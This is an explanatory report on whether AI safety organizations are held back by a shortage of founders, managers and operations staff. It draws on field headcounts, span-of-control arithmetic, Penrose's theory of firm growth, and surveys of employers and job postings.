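# The shortage of founders, managers and operations staff in AI safety organizations

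## The claim and the people it concerns

AI safety is the field that deals with serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers try to make AI systems do what their makers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, and work on rules that governments might set. Some work on safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others work in universities and public bodies. Many of the rest work at AI safety organizations, which are nonprofits, companies and institutes whose main purpose is to reduce these risks. Most of these organizations are young and small.

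A growing number of people in AI safety argue that a shortage of founders, managers and operations staff, rather than of researchers, now limits the field's size. In the strongest version of the argument, donors have, or will soon have, more money than existing organizations can spend well, and thousands of people want to do the research, many of them already trained for it. But researchers need employers, and too few people can start organizations, raise money, manage teams, and handle contracts and payroll. As a result, money stays with donors while capable researchers take other work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, holds a version of this view. Its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) says that a lack of senior managers and operational leaders already limits growth.

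The argument needs both of its premises about supply, and the one about money is recent. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on interviews with 31 researchers, leaders and funders, concluded that technical organizations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funds. Such an organization cannot pay another manager, however many are looking for work.

### Three shortages, and one that people confuse with them

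Some people who make the claim mean that too few people start organizations, others that too few can manage staff, and others that too few can handle operations, the non-research work that keeps an organization going. Any one of these shortages can exist without the other two.

Shortages of founders, managers and operations staff would cause different problems and need different remedies. If only founders were scarce, existing organizations would grow, but a researcher whose ideas fitted none of them would have nowhere to pursue those ideas. If only managers were scarce, the field would have many teams of five that could never grow to thirty. If only operations staff were scarce, researchers and directors would spend their weeks on visas, leases and invoices. An incubator, which helps would-be founders form a team and a funded plan, does little for a forty-person institute that has spent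 a year looking for a head of operations.

The shortage of senior researchers is a separate problem, though people often describe it in the same words. MATS, a training program in Berkeley and London that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and named the scarcity of senior people who can supervise juniors as a major limit on technical organizations. Supervising here means giving scientific guidance on which question to choose, whether the method is sound and where the results are mistaken, which even an excellent chief operating officer cannot do. People confuse the two shortages partly because "management" covers both kinds of work, and partly because the same person often does both in a small organization.

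### Founders, managers and operations staff

A founder starts an organization and is responsible for its direction, its money and its first hires. In 2023, for example, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Two years later it had about 19 full-time staff.

A people manager is responsible for the work of particular employees. The manager sets goals with them, gives feedback, notices when somebody is stuck, and holds people to what they agreed to do. At MATS, for example, the staff who have risen to lead teams of research managers are people managers.

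Research managers have a narrower role: they plan, track and support other people's research without necessarily setting its direction. Daniel Filan is a senior research manager at MATS. The program's job advertisement, *Research Manager*, describes talking with fellows and their mentors about what a project needs, commenting on papers, sometimes joining the research team in a supporting role, and checking that the project has a workable plan for reaching its goal. According to 80,000 Hours, research managers need some knowledge of the research they oversee, though less than the researchers have. The mentor supervises the research and decides whether the research question is sensible.

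Operations work divides into hard and soft operations. Hard operations are specialist functions such as payroll, accounting, law and human resources. An accountant who has run payroll for a hospital can run it for an AI safety organization with little retraining. Soft operations are program, talent and general management, for which employers usually want knowledge of the field. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) is a clear example. Three or four times a year, the program manager finds possible mentors, gathers evaluations of them from a selection committee, and proposes how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas. MATS likens the job to grantmaking and asks for taste in AI safety research. The hospital accountant could learn the scheduling in a week, but would need much longer to learn to judge which of two researchers has the better agenda.

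"Generalist" is the loosest of these words. It means someone hired for management, operations or program work rather than research or another specialty. The term covers most managers and most soft operations staff, but not accountants or lawyers. A chief of staff is the standard example. In *Expression of Interest*, 80,000 Hours advertised in May 2026 for one to work beside its director of operations as an adviser and take over much of the work of leading the team. Many generalists work in fieldbuilding, the part of AI safety that recruits and trains people and provides them with offices, events and career advice.

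### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The terms above classify people by job, but surveys of the field often classify them by aptitude. These surveys use terms from yams and colleagues, who divided research talent into three types.

Connectors create research agendas. They link theory to experiments and choose what to test based on their own model of the problem. The interviewers' examples included Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a research organization with its own agenda, which is a natural job for a connector. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. The interviewers' central example was Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators, project managers and people managers. The research managers at MATS describe their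 own role this way.

Most small research organizations began with one Connector who wanted a team to pursue an idea, so a founder may have no talent for management, and someone who manages well may not have an idea for an organization. Amplifiers have some technical ability by definition, so when employers say in surveys that they want Amplifiers, this is evidence about the need for research managers and program leads, but very little evidence about the need for bookkeepers.

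### How many people work in the field

The fullest count of the field, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE, the amount of work one full-time employee does), with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance, policy and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of technical organizations grew by about 24 percent a year and their staff by about 21 percent. Non-technical staff growth sped up around 2023, though a straight line still fits the whole period well. The rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 percent a year, but part of it may be due to a more complete list.

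The count covers 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations. Staff numbers came from their websites, with a guess at the relevant share for organizations that also do other work. The total includes safety teams at frontier AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so AI safety organizations proper employ fewer than 1,100 people. It misses people who work on safety without calling it that, especially in universities, and probably many in Chinese institutes. Individual entries err in both directions. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list has 10. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 full-time equivalents listed there belonged in the count. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

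Other figures suggest that the true number is higher. The 80,000 Hours guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) also puts the field at over a thousand people by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. But it reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety roles. Unless BlueDot defines these roles more broadly, that would leave implausibly few people who didn't take its courses, even allowing for a year's growth. The number of organizations may also be higher than the 115 in the count. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put it at about 150 in the discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

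Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Another year of 21 percent growth would raise the number of technical staff from the 620 then active to about 750. The columnist Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

The number of managers and operations staff in the field is harder to estimate. The split between technical and non-technical work does not show it, because a governance researcher counts as non-technical and the office manager of a technical laboratory counts as technical. A rough estimate from April 2026 puts a few hundred people in non-research work and a few thousand in research. That is more researchers than the total number of people counted in the field seven months earlier, so the two figures must use different definitions, and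 the ratio of non-research staff to researchers is only a guess.

The typical employer in the count is small. Of the 70 technical entries, 55 have ten full-time-equivalent staff or fewer, and some of those are a professor's research group or one person working alone. In a team that small, the founder is usually also the manager and often handles operations too.

More than 20 fellowships, typically paid programs of a few months, now train people for AI safety research. Kairos, which supports student groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace and several programs in Berkeley, expect these fellowships to train about 2,000 people in 2026, and possibly as many as 2,500. Fellowships for all other kinds of work will train around 300. The number of research places for 2026 is roughly twice the size of the whole field as counted in 2025. Some people will do two fellowships in a row,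 and others will return to a degree or a previous job, so the number looking for jobs in the field will be smaller than the number of places. It would have to be far smaller to match growth of 21 percent a year.

### Why the claim spread in 2025 and 2026

The fellowships made the supply of willing researchers easy to see, and the large donations expected from the AI industry did the same for money. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. By November Anthropic had gone public at $1.5 trillion, and an Associated Press story, published by KSL as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the pledge at $112 billion. Nobody knows how much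 will reach AI safety, since the likely donors also care about global health and animal welfare. But AI safety grants now total hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so one percent of the pledge would exceed a year's grants. Transformer's reporter gave reasons to expect a sizeable share. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has long funded AI safety work, and funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy are ready to advise them. The same article also gave reasons for doubt, including that donors from the industry may not fund its critics. The money will not arrive all at once, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

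The claim is older than the prospect of this money. In 2023 Asya Bergal wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was understaffed and kept losing fund managers. In May 2024 yams and colleagues reported that technical organizations of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers most. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, listed chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, and two months later Kidd argued that founders were scarce too. On the podcast *Into AI Safety* in February 2026, he called the search for Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of fieldbuilding. At least three essays on the difficulty of hiring generalists and operations staff appeared within a few weeks in April 2026, including one in which Kairos and Constellation announced a training program for generalists. Most of these writers train, place or advise the people they describe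 as scarce, so they see hiring up close but also have a stake in the conclusion. Kidd, for one, disclosed his stake at the top of his essay.

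## How a lack of managers limits the number of researchers

Suppose an AI safety organization has a grant large enough to pay one more researcher. Its staff have to advertise the post, read the applications, interview the best candidates, draw up a contract, perhaps arrange a visa, and put the new researcher on the payroll. A senior researcher then has to find a project that suits both the person and the organization, look at the first results, and say so if the approach isn't working. For as long as the new researcher stays, a manager also has to give feedback, deal with problems and review the work once or twice a year.

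A grant can cover a new researcher's salary, but most of the hours spent managing and mentoring them come from existing staff. While those staff have time to spare, funding one more salary adds one more useful researcher. Once they run out of time, the organization can still hire, but the new researcher either gets too little attention or takes it from colleagues. Interviewees told MATS that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, even when money is available. By contrast, some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

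Funding can pay for managers too, but a research organization needs many of them, and someone has to recruit and train them as well.

### How many managers a research staff needs

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. With R researchers and a span of s, an organization needs R/s managers for the researchers, R/s² directors for the managers, and so on up to a single head. The whole series adds up to

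R/s + R/s² + R/s³ + … = R/(s − 1).

For 60 researchers and a span of six, the formula gives 12. Rounding up to whole people at each level makes it 13, with ten managers, two directors and one head. A span of four requires 15 managers, four directors and one head, or 20 people in total. These figures are illustrative and assume that everyone in these roles manages full time. A research lead who spends half the week on experiments can manage perhaps three people instead of six.

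Rounding up the number of managers matters most in small organizations. A founder who can manage at most six researchers needs a second manager to add a seventh, so the budget has to grow by two salaries for one more researcher. Exchange Press (2026), a trade publisher for child care businesses, describes a similar problem among owners of three centers. They cannot afford a full-time supervisor, and the director of one center cannot run it well while also dealing with trouble at the other two. Exchange Press advises owners to avoid having two or three centers, or to raise enough money in advance to pay for supervision. An AI safety organization with seven or eight researchers is in much the same position if its donors will pay for researchers but not for a second manager.

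### How fast an organization can grow

Adding managers takes time, which limits how quickly an organization can grow as well as how large it can be today. Suppose that managers can spend a share f of their time on new staff, and that each hire takes c manager-years to recruit and settle in. An organization with R researchers has R/s managers, who together have f·R/s manager-years to spend on newcomers each year. That is enough for f·R/(c·s) hires, so yearly growth is at most

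f/(c·s).

If managers spend one day a week on newcomers (f = 0.2), each hire takes about five weeks of one manager's time (c = 0.1), and there are six researchers per manager (s = 6), the limit is 33 percent a year. In the organization with 60 researchers, the ten managers would have two manager-years for newcomers, enough for 20 hires. To double the staff in a year, they would have to spend three days a week on newcomers (f = 0.6), leaving two days for the 60 people already there.

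The values of all three inputs are illustrative. Anyone inside an organization can read s off its staff chart, but f is harder to measure because few managers record which hours went to new people. Measuring c is hardest, because its hours are spread across several people and many months and include time spent on candidates who never join. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, says that openings for generalists often seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Reading 300 applications at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, a quarter of the roughly 200 hours in 0.1 manager-years. If the search fails, the organization spends those hours again on the next one.

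The 33 percent limit is also too high, for two reasons. First, if six of the 60 researchers leave each year, six of the 20 hires only replace them, and growth falls to 23 percent. Second, an organization must also hire a manager for every six new researchers if it wants to keep its span at six. If a manager takes 0.3 manager-years to find and settle in, the same two manager-years are enough to add about 13 researchers and two managers, so growth is about 22 percent even if nobody leaves.

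Span and spare time also depend on each other. If six reports take up 80 percent of a manager's week, each takes about 13 percent. A manager with fewer reports has more time for new staff, and one with seven has almost none. The table applies this to the organization with 60 researchers, with c still at 0.1.

| Reports per manager | Managers, directors and head needed | Managers' time left for new staff | Highest yearly growth |
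|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 47% | 117% |
| 5 | 16 | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | 13 | 20% | 33% |
| 7 | 12 | 7% | 10% |

If each manager has seven reports instead of six, the organization needs one fewer manager but gives up more than two-thirds of its possible growth. A donor who favors grantees with few managers is therefore choosing slow growth, perhaps without realizing it.

Some teams in the field have grown much faster than 33 percent. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, tripled. Everyone in a team of four can help with hiring, so at 0.1 person-years per hire, six hires take 15 percent of each person's time for a year. The review suggests, as a guess, that faster growth might have lowered these teams' quality.

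The arithmetic also doesn't prove that a shortage of managers is limiting the growth of the field as a whole. The field's technical staff grows by about 21 percent a year. If each manager has six reports and each new hire takes a tenth of a manager's year (c = 0.1), managers could support that growth by spending 13 percent of their time on new hires. If each hire takes twice as long, they would need 25 percent, which is a lot for people who also do research. Without measurements of c, nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

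### Penrose, Lucas and Garicano

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's own managers limit how fast it can grow. She wrote in *The Growth of the Firm* (1960) that every expansion draws on the managers a firm already has, so they limit how much it can plan or carry out, even if it can buy everything else it needs.

A firm cannot overcome this limit by hiring managers from outside, because it needs managers who know the firm and have worked together in it. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, paraphrases Penrose as saying that a firm needs its existing managers even to greet the new ones, let alone to instruct them. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain that experienced managers have to approve new plans and teach newcomers things that nobody has written down.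 As a result, a firm that expands very fast uses up their time on the expansion, trains few new managers, and is likely to stall in the next period.

The limit rises after each expansion, however, because the managers who planned it have time again and know more than before, and the new staff have gained experience. Penrose thought a firm could keep growing indefinitely as long as its administration could adapt to each new size. The economists Edward Prescott and Michael Visscher reached a similar result with a model, explained in QuantEcon's *Organization Capital*, in which a firm gradually gathers information about its staff and its costs rise with the speed of growth but not with size. For AI safety, this would mean that an institute of 30 people could eventually grow to 300, but not by next year, however large the donation.

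Penrose's main example was the Hercules Powder Company, an American explosives maker where she spent six weeks in 1954. It grew from a thousand employees when it was organized in 1913 to 11,365 by 1956, or about 6 percent a year. The company was also cautious with money and paid for nearly all its growth out of its own earnings, so a shortage of managers may not have been what limited it to that rate.

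Robert Lucas's *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978) models an economy in which people differ in managerial talent and can each be either a manager or an employee. A talented manager makes the whole firm more productive, but each additional employee adds less than the one before. The most talented people therefore run the largest firms, and people below a certain level of talent do better as employees. Lucas used "span of control" to mean this diminishing return, not the number of direct reports. If good managers are scarce, his model predicts smaller organizations and some weak managers in charge, but no fixed limit on hiring.

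In Lucas's model, people become managers because managing pays them more, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that leading an organization in this field often brings no more status or money than technical research does. If that is right, some of the field's best potential managers are probably still doing research, and a head count of managers is a poor measure of the field's managerial talent.

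Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) comes closest to describing a research team. In his model, junior workers solve the common problems and pass the hard ones up to somebody who knows more, which saves the experts time. In later work, he and Rossi-Hansberg added that specialists can concentrate on a narrow set of problems only if they communicate and coordinate with others, which takes resources.

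Suppose a senior researcher has 24 hours a week to help juniors with problems, and each problem takes two hours. The senior researcher can support four juniors if each brings three problems a week, but 12 if each brings only one. An organization short of senior time has a strong reason to hire the most independent people it can find. MATS found organizations choosing people who needed very little supervision. These organizations relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with a candidate, because they couldn't risk a mistake. A shortage of supervisors may therefore show up as a very high hiring bar that excludes capable juniors, rather than as a long list of vacancies.

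### Tests of Penrose's limit

If Penrose was right, a firm that grows very fast in one year should grow more slowly in the next. Economists have tested this on ordinary companies, though apparently never on research nonprofits. Tan and Mahoney described the results up to the mid-2000s as "supportive, but not robust". They studied Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. Firms sustained their growth better when they had sent more staff from Japan at the start and when they had more experience at home. In an earlier paper, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, they found a larger slowdown in firms whose units in different countries needed more coordination.

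Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose’s Theory* (2026), using data on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 to repeat a study of 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured growth in employees, excluding those gained by buying another company. A Dutch firm that grew ten percentage points faster in one year grew about 4.4 points more slowly in the next. The slowdown was about five points for small Dutch firms and three for large ones, but only about one point in the Swedish study. The average Dutch firm had some 13 employees, so these firms are closer in size to AI safety organizations than the companies Penrose wrote about.

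Neither study measured what managers did with their time, and fast growth followed by slow growth can have other causes. A firm may hire five people for one large contract and then need nobody for a year. The method also probably exaggerates the slowdown. Both studies compared each firm with its own average, so one very good year raises the average and makes growth in the other years look low, even if growth is pure chance. This distortion is larger when there are fewer years of data. It could therefore explain part of the difference between the two results, since the Dutch firms had about four yearly observations each and the Swedish firms about nine. The tests give fair support to the idea that rapid growth is hard to repeat, but weaker support to the idea that managers are the reason.

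An organization might get managers more quickly by taking over another organization that already has them. The Swedish study found that firms grew faster in the year after an acquisition. In the Dutch data, Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found slightly slower growth in the first year and faster growth two to four years after the acquisition. The early slowdown was worse in small and young firms, which usually have less experience of absorbing another company. Two AI safety organizations that merged to share a management team would probably have a hard first year too.

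### Management hours and supervision hours

The arithmetic so far is for a single manager who does everything, but in a research organization two people can often divide the work. A manager from outside the team can take over weekly planning, deadlines, requests for computing time, disputes between colleagues and the paperwork for performance reviews. The senior researcher still has to supervise the research. The manager can also run hiring, but someone who knows the subject has to judge the candidates' research.

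Employers seem to accept this division. Several growing organizations told yams and colleagues in 2024 that any manager they hired had to be able to compromise and work well with others. Research vision would be welcome, but the existing leaders could supply it. The organizations had also noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise.

The number of junior posts a research manager creates depends on how much of senior researchers' supervision time goes to management. Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week for juniors, and each junior needs five hours, of which three are scientific guidance and two are management. The senior researcher can then supervise four juniors. If a research manager takes over the management, the senior researcher can guide six. A research manager who works with two such senior researchers raises the number of juniors from eight to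 12, and spends 24 hours a week managing them. A second research manager would not raise it further, because each senior researcher has only two hours left and a seventh junior would need three. If management took only half an hour of the five, the first research manager would create no posts either, because each senior researcher would still have time to guide only four juniors.

People who plan training programs or grants therefore need to know whose time is in short supply, and published accounts don't always make this clear. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, for example, lists research managers among the senior researchers who could mentor juniors, although it also says that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

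AI tools may be changing how much guidance juniors need. In interviews, people told MATS that junior engineers often accept AI-written code without questioning it and others then have to rewrite it, while senior engineers catch the bad designs. Juniors who use these tools might produce more but also need more checking. Interviewees also said that organizations expect to want fewer juniors for purely technical work within two to five years. If that happens, the number of juniors a senior researcher can guide will matter less than the number of people who can work without guidance.

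### When an operations hire creates research posts

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers. For example, suppose that a new head of operations at the organization with 60 researchers takes over scheduling, contracts and visas, so that each hire takes 0.07 manager-years instead of 0.1. The managers' two manager-years would then cover 28 hires a year instead of 20.

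The organization must pay nine more salaries, for those eight extra researchers and the head of operations. If the search for the head of operations takes 0.3 manager-years, the managers can recruit three fewer researchers while it lasts.

In a small organization, an operations manager makes room for more researchers by freeing the founder's time. A founder might spend 32 hours a week managing six researchers and another 15 on payroll, the lease and reports to donors. If an operations manager takes over those 15 hours, the founder can manage two more researchers without working longer. The organization then pays three salaries to gain two researchers, so a part-time operations manager may be the better choice at this size. But if the founder is the only person who can supervise the research, the 15 hours an operations manager frees may be the only supervision time the organization can add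 that year.

The same hire may also create no research posts. If the organization with 60 researchers can fund only ten more, and its managers already have time to take on 20, a head of operations will not change the number it hires. The appointment also will not add researchers if the managers spend all their time on technical interviews and on teaching newcomers the research, since a head of operations can do neither. It may still be sensible if, for example, the accounts are late or the managers are exhausted. But a donor who pays for the post to get more researchers should first ask whose time it will free, and whether that person would use the time to hire and supervise.

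### Enlarging an organization or founding another

The field can add research posts by enlarging its organizations or founding new ones, and both need people who can lead or run an organization. A new organization doesn't have to wait until an existing one has enough managers to grow. Growing at 33 percent a year, the organization with 60 researchers needs almost two and a half years to add another 60, while ten founders who each hire six people could add that many in one year.

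In exchange for the speed, they would need more staff who don't do research. Every organization has to raise money, report to a board, keep accounts and obey employment law, whether it has six researchers or 60. Suppose this work takes two full-time people in an organization of either size. One organization with 60 researchers then needs 15 people who don't do research: the 13 managers, directors and head from the earlier calculation, plus these two. Ten organizations with six researchers each need 30, because each has one manager and its own two people for the fixed work. A fiscal sponsor, an established legal entity that hosts projects and handles their administration, can reduce the difference. If sponsors did half of the fixed work and needed few extra staff to do it for many projects, the ten organizations would need about 20 non-research staff of their own.

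Chain stores and restaurants offer a partial comparison. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies of American firms, from 1994 and 1996, in which companies that franchised grew faster than companies that opened and ran their own outlets. Each franchise owner takes on much of the management that the company would otherwise have to supply. But a franchise owner gets a tested product and an instruction manual, while the founder of a research organization usually has to work out what it should do.

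Where the founders come from matters as much as the fixed costs. If they were researchers who managed nobody, or managers in another industry, the field would gain management capacity. If all ten were the managers at the organization with 60 researchers, the field would gain ten organizations, but those 60 researchers would have no manager.

Hercules was created when an American court broke up the explosives company DuPont, so it began with nine plants and a thousand employees. Penrose used the case to argue that splitting up a large company often does not reduce efficiency, provided that the company's advantage came from its ability to expand rather than its size. An AI safety team that left its employer together to form a new organization would have a similar start. Its members would already know how to work with one another, but their old employer would have to build a new team.

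## What surveys and hiring rounds show

Since 2024, at least six groups have asked AI safety employers what kinds of people they need and cannot find. Most held interviews or informal conversations, and a few sent questionnaires. In nearly all of the studies since 2025, employers reported a shortage of experienced people, but they disagreed about what kind of experienced people they lack. They disagreed partly because the interviewers chose organizations of different sizes.

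### Small organizations and growing ones

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. They then ranked the types of people each kind of employer wanted. Technical organizations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly, followed by machine-learning engineers. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff ranked Amplifiers above Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies ranked Iterators above Amplifiers because they had a long backlog of experiments to run.

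Organizations with 10 to 30 staff typically began to have a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached 20. In smaller ones, the founders could usually manage the people and projects themselves.

Few organizations have 20 or more staff. These larger organizations employ a disproportionate share of the researchers, but most employers in the field would not notice a shortage that begins at that size.

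Before Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, he was very worried that operations would hold it back. In 2023, soon after the start, he wrote that he no longer worried, because many good operations people wanted to enter AI safety, and fiscal sponsors and other outside organizations could take over some of the work. He thought earlier organizations had struggled largely because they offered operations staff an unattractive job, sometimes described as everything nobody else wanted to do.

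This is good evidence that a new organization could find its first operations staff in 2023, but weak evidence about senior posts at larger organizations, because Apollo had only just begun to hire. It took another two years to reach roughly the size at which the 2024 interviewees began to need Amplifiers. Hobbhahn was also arguing that more people should start organizations, and an operations shortage would have weakened his case.

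A more recent exception is a small, established research organization whose leader told Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili in early 2026 that finding operations staff was not among its main problems. It had filled its latest difficult post through a personal referral. Linnik and Ismaili, who later wrote *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), approached about 20 organizations in this first round of research. They obtained seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most of the respondents ran operations, finance or hiring at fieldbuilding and governance organizations.

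Other respondents still had trouble hiring. Linnik and Ismaili thought both accounts could be true, because an organization with good contacts can fill its one vacancy while a less connected organization searches without success. Someone who matches candidates with employers told them that about half the roles filled this way each year were in or near operations. That shows steady demand for such staff, but not that they are hard to find.

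### The senior posts that employers name

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who ran organizations working on advanced AI. They asked whom these organizations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists four profiles that employers struggled to find: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know AI safety. Only the chief of staff is a management post. The summary doesn't report how many employers named each profile.

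A year later 80,000 Hours cited two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker it did not name. In both, employers reported the most difficulty filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers. 80,000 Hours gave no sample size, question wording or figures for either survey, so readers cannot tell how many employers reported difficulty or how much they had. Its own survey is probably the survey of 38, although the 2025 summary had a more varied list. The grantmaker does not seem to have published its results.

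How much experience employers want is also unclear. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls for research managers and for executives who have managed teams of 30 or more. Yet Barnes concluded from the survey of 38 that applicants often do not need ten years of experience. Several respondents thought that, outside technical research, talent or one to three years spent building a relevant skill could be enough with a short course or fellowship. Both can be right if employers were thinking of different jobs. An organization might hire a program associate with two years of experience but require ten for its chief operating officer.

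In 23 interviews that John Teichman held for MATS in late 2025, people at AI safety organizations instead described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise. MATS chose the organizations, most of them technical, from its own knowledge of the field. Interviewees also expected more demand for Amplifiers, especially in governance and policy, where somebody has to manage projects that involve several organizations and turn technical findings into action. Teichman summarized his impressions of the interviews and did not count how many people gave each answer.

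In the 2024 interviews, few organizations wanted more Connectors, the people who originate research agendas. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over running experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that nobody there had expressly assessed it, though a training program would need to know this to prepare people for jobs two years away.

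For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the course provider BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot reports that their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks. Its example profiles include engineers, research leads, communications leads and policy leads, but no operations managers. The page is undated and does not name the organizations. It adds to the evidence that experience is scarce but does not support the claim about operations.

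*Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which summarizes answers from 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk, makes a broader claim. It reports that attendees generally agreed that talent was the main constraint on AI safety. But the questionnaire covered the size of the risk, the likely date of human-level AI and the division of resources between causes. One of the people who ran it said that the points of agreement came from these data and from memos written for the event. A critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared one set of views, which he guessed might represent 30 percent of thinking in the field.

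"Talent" could also mean anyone from a junior engineer to a chief executive. One respondent wanted recruitment to concentrate on experienced people who could start and lead organizations. Respondents could also choose up to three subfields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. These leaders apparently did not think more technical research was the most urgent use of extra resources, but they were not asked whether a shortage of managers was holding it back.

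### What happens when organizations advertise

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation wrote that research posts at many organizations attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements. They had spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months, and had two years' experience of running talent programs as well as hiring for themselves. For these figures, they cited their experience and anecdotes from organizations they knew, and did not publish a tally of hiring rounds.

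The result also depends on what counts as qualified. Applicants for non-research posts needed strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. An employer willing to teach AI safety would count more people as qualified. Research posts have their own requirements, so the two figures do not measure applicants against the same standard.

Linnik and Ismaili's second round consisted of 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters inside it. One organization had received 670 applications for a single special projects post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round looked qualified to go straight to the next stage, which seems to contradict the figure of zero to five.

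The two figures probably describe different stages of a hiring round. Another organization told Linnik and Ismaili that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. If 15 of 20 promising applicants failed such a trial, five would remain, which is the upper end of Kairos and Constellation's range. Nobody has followed enough rounds from application to offer to know whether this is typical.

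Employers also disagree about how many people apply. Several participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first round said that open searches for generalists had produced few applications. This disagreement may arise because well-known organizations get hundreds of applications while obscure ones get ten, or because some employers were thinking only of serious applicants. Recruiters in the second round complained that AI tools had tailored some applications so closely to the job description that the applicants could not discuss them on a call, so a rise in applications does not necessarily mean more viable candidates.

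Interviewees reported that posts stay open for months, but a lack of suitable people is not the only possible cause. Some employers would apparently rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong appointment. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The job stayed open all that time even though at least one applicant was good enough to reach the eighth stage.

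The sources disagree more fundamentally about candidates from outside the field. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that Amplifiers were in good supply in the general workforce, and that organizations often succeeded in hiring people with little exposure to AI safety. They also found that too few were moving in from other fields or up from technical posts to meet demand. Two years later, Kairos and Constellation considered knowledge of the field essential for most soft operations. The jobs may explain some of the difference, since managing a research project and choosing which people to admit to a fellowship require different knowledge, but the sources also disagree about how much an outsider needs to know before starting.

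### What organizations advertise for

Job advertisements can be used to check what employers say in interviews. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek analyzed AI safety and security postings from 540 organizations on the 80,000 Hours job board, covering March 2023 to March 2026. She used the skill labels that 80,000 Hours attaches to each posting, and looked separately at 349 leadership postings, which she identified by words such as "chief", "head" or "director" in the title.

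| Skill label | Share of all posts | Share of leadership posts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

A post can have several labels. The operations figures are too high because the board counted strategy as operations until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers the operations share of all posts to about 15 percent. Finance and legal skills each appear in only 1.2 percent of posts, which fits the view that specialists in hard operations are not the main need.

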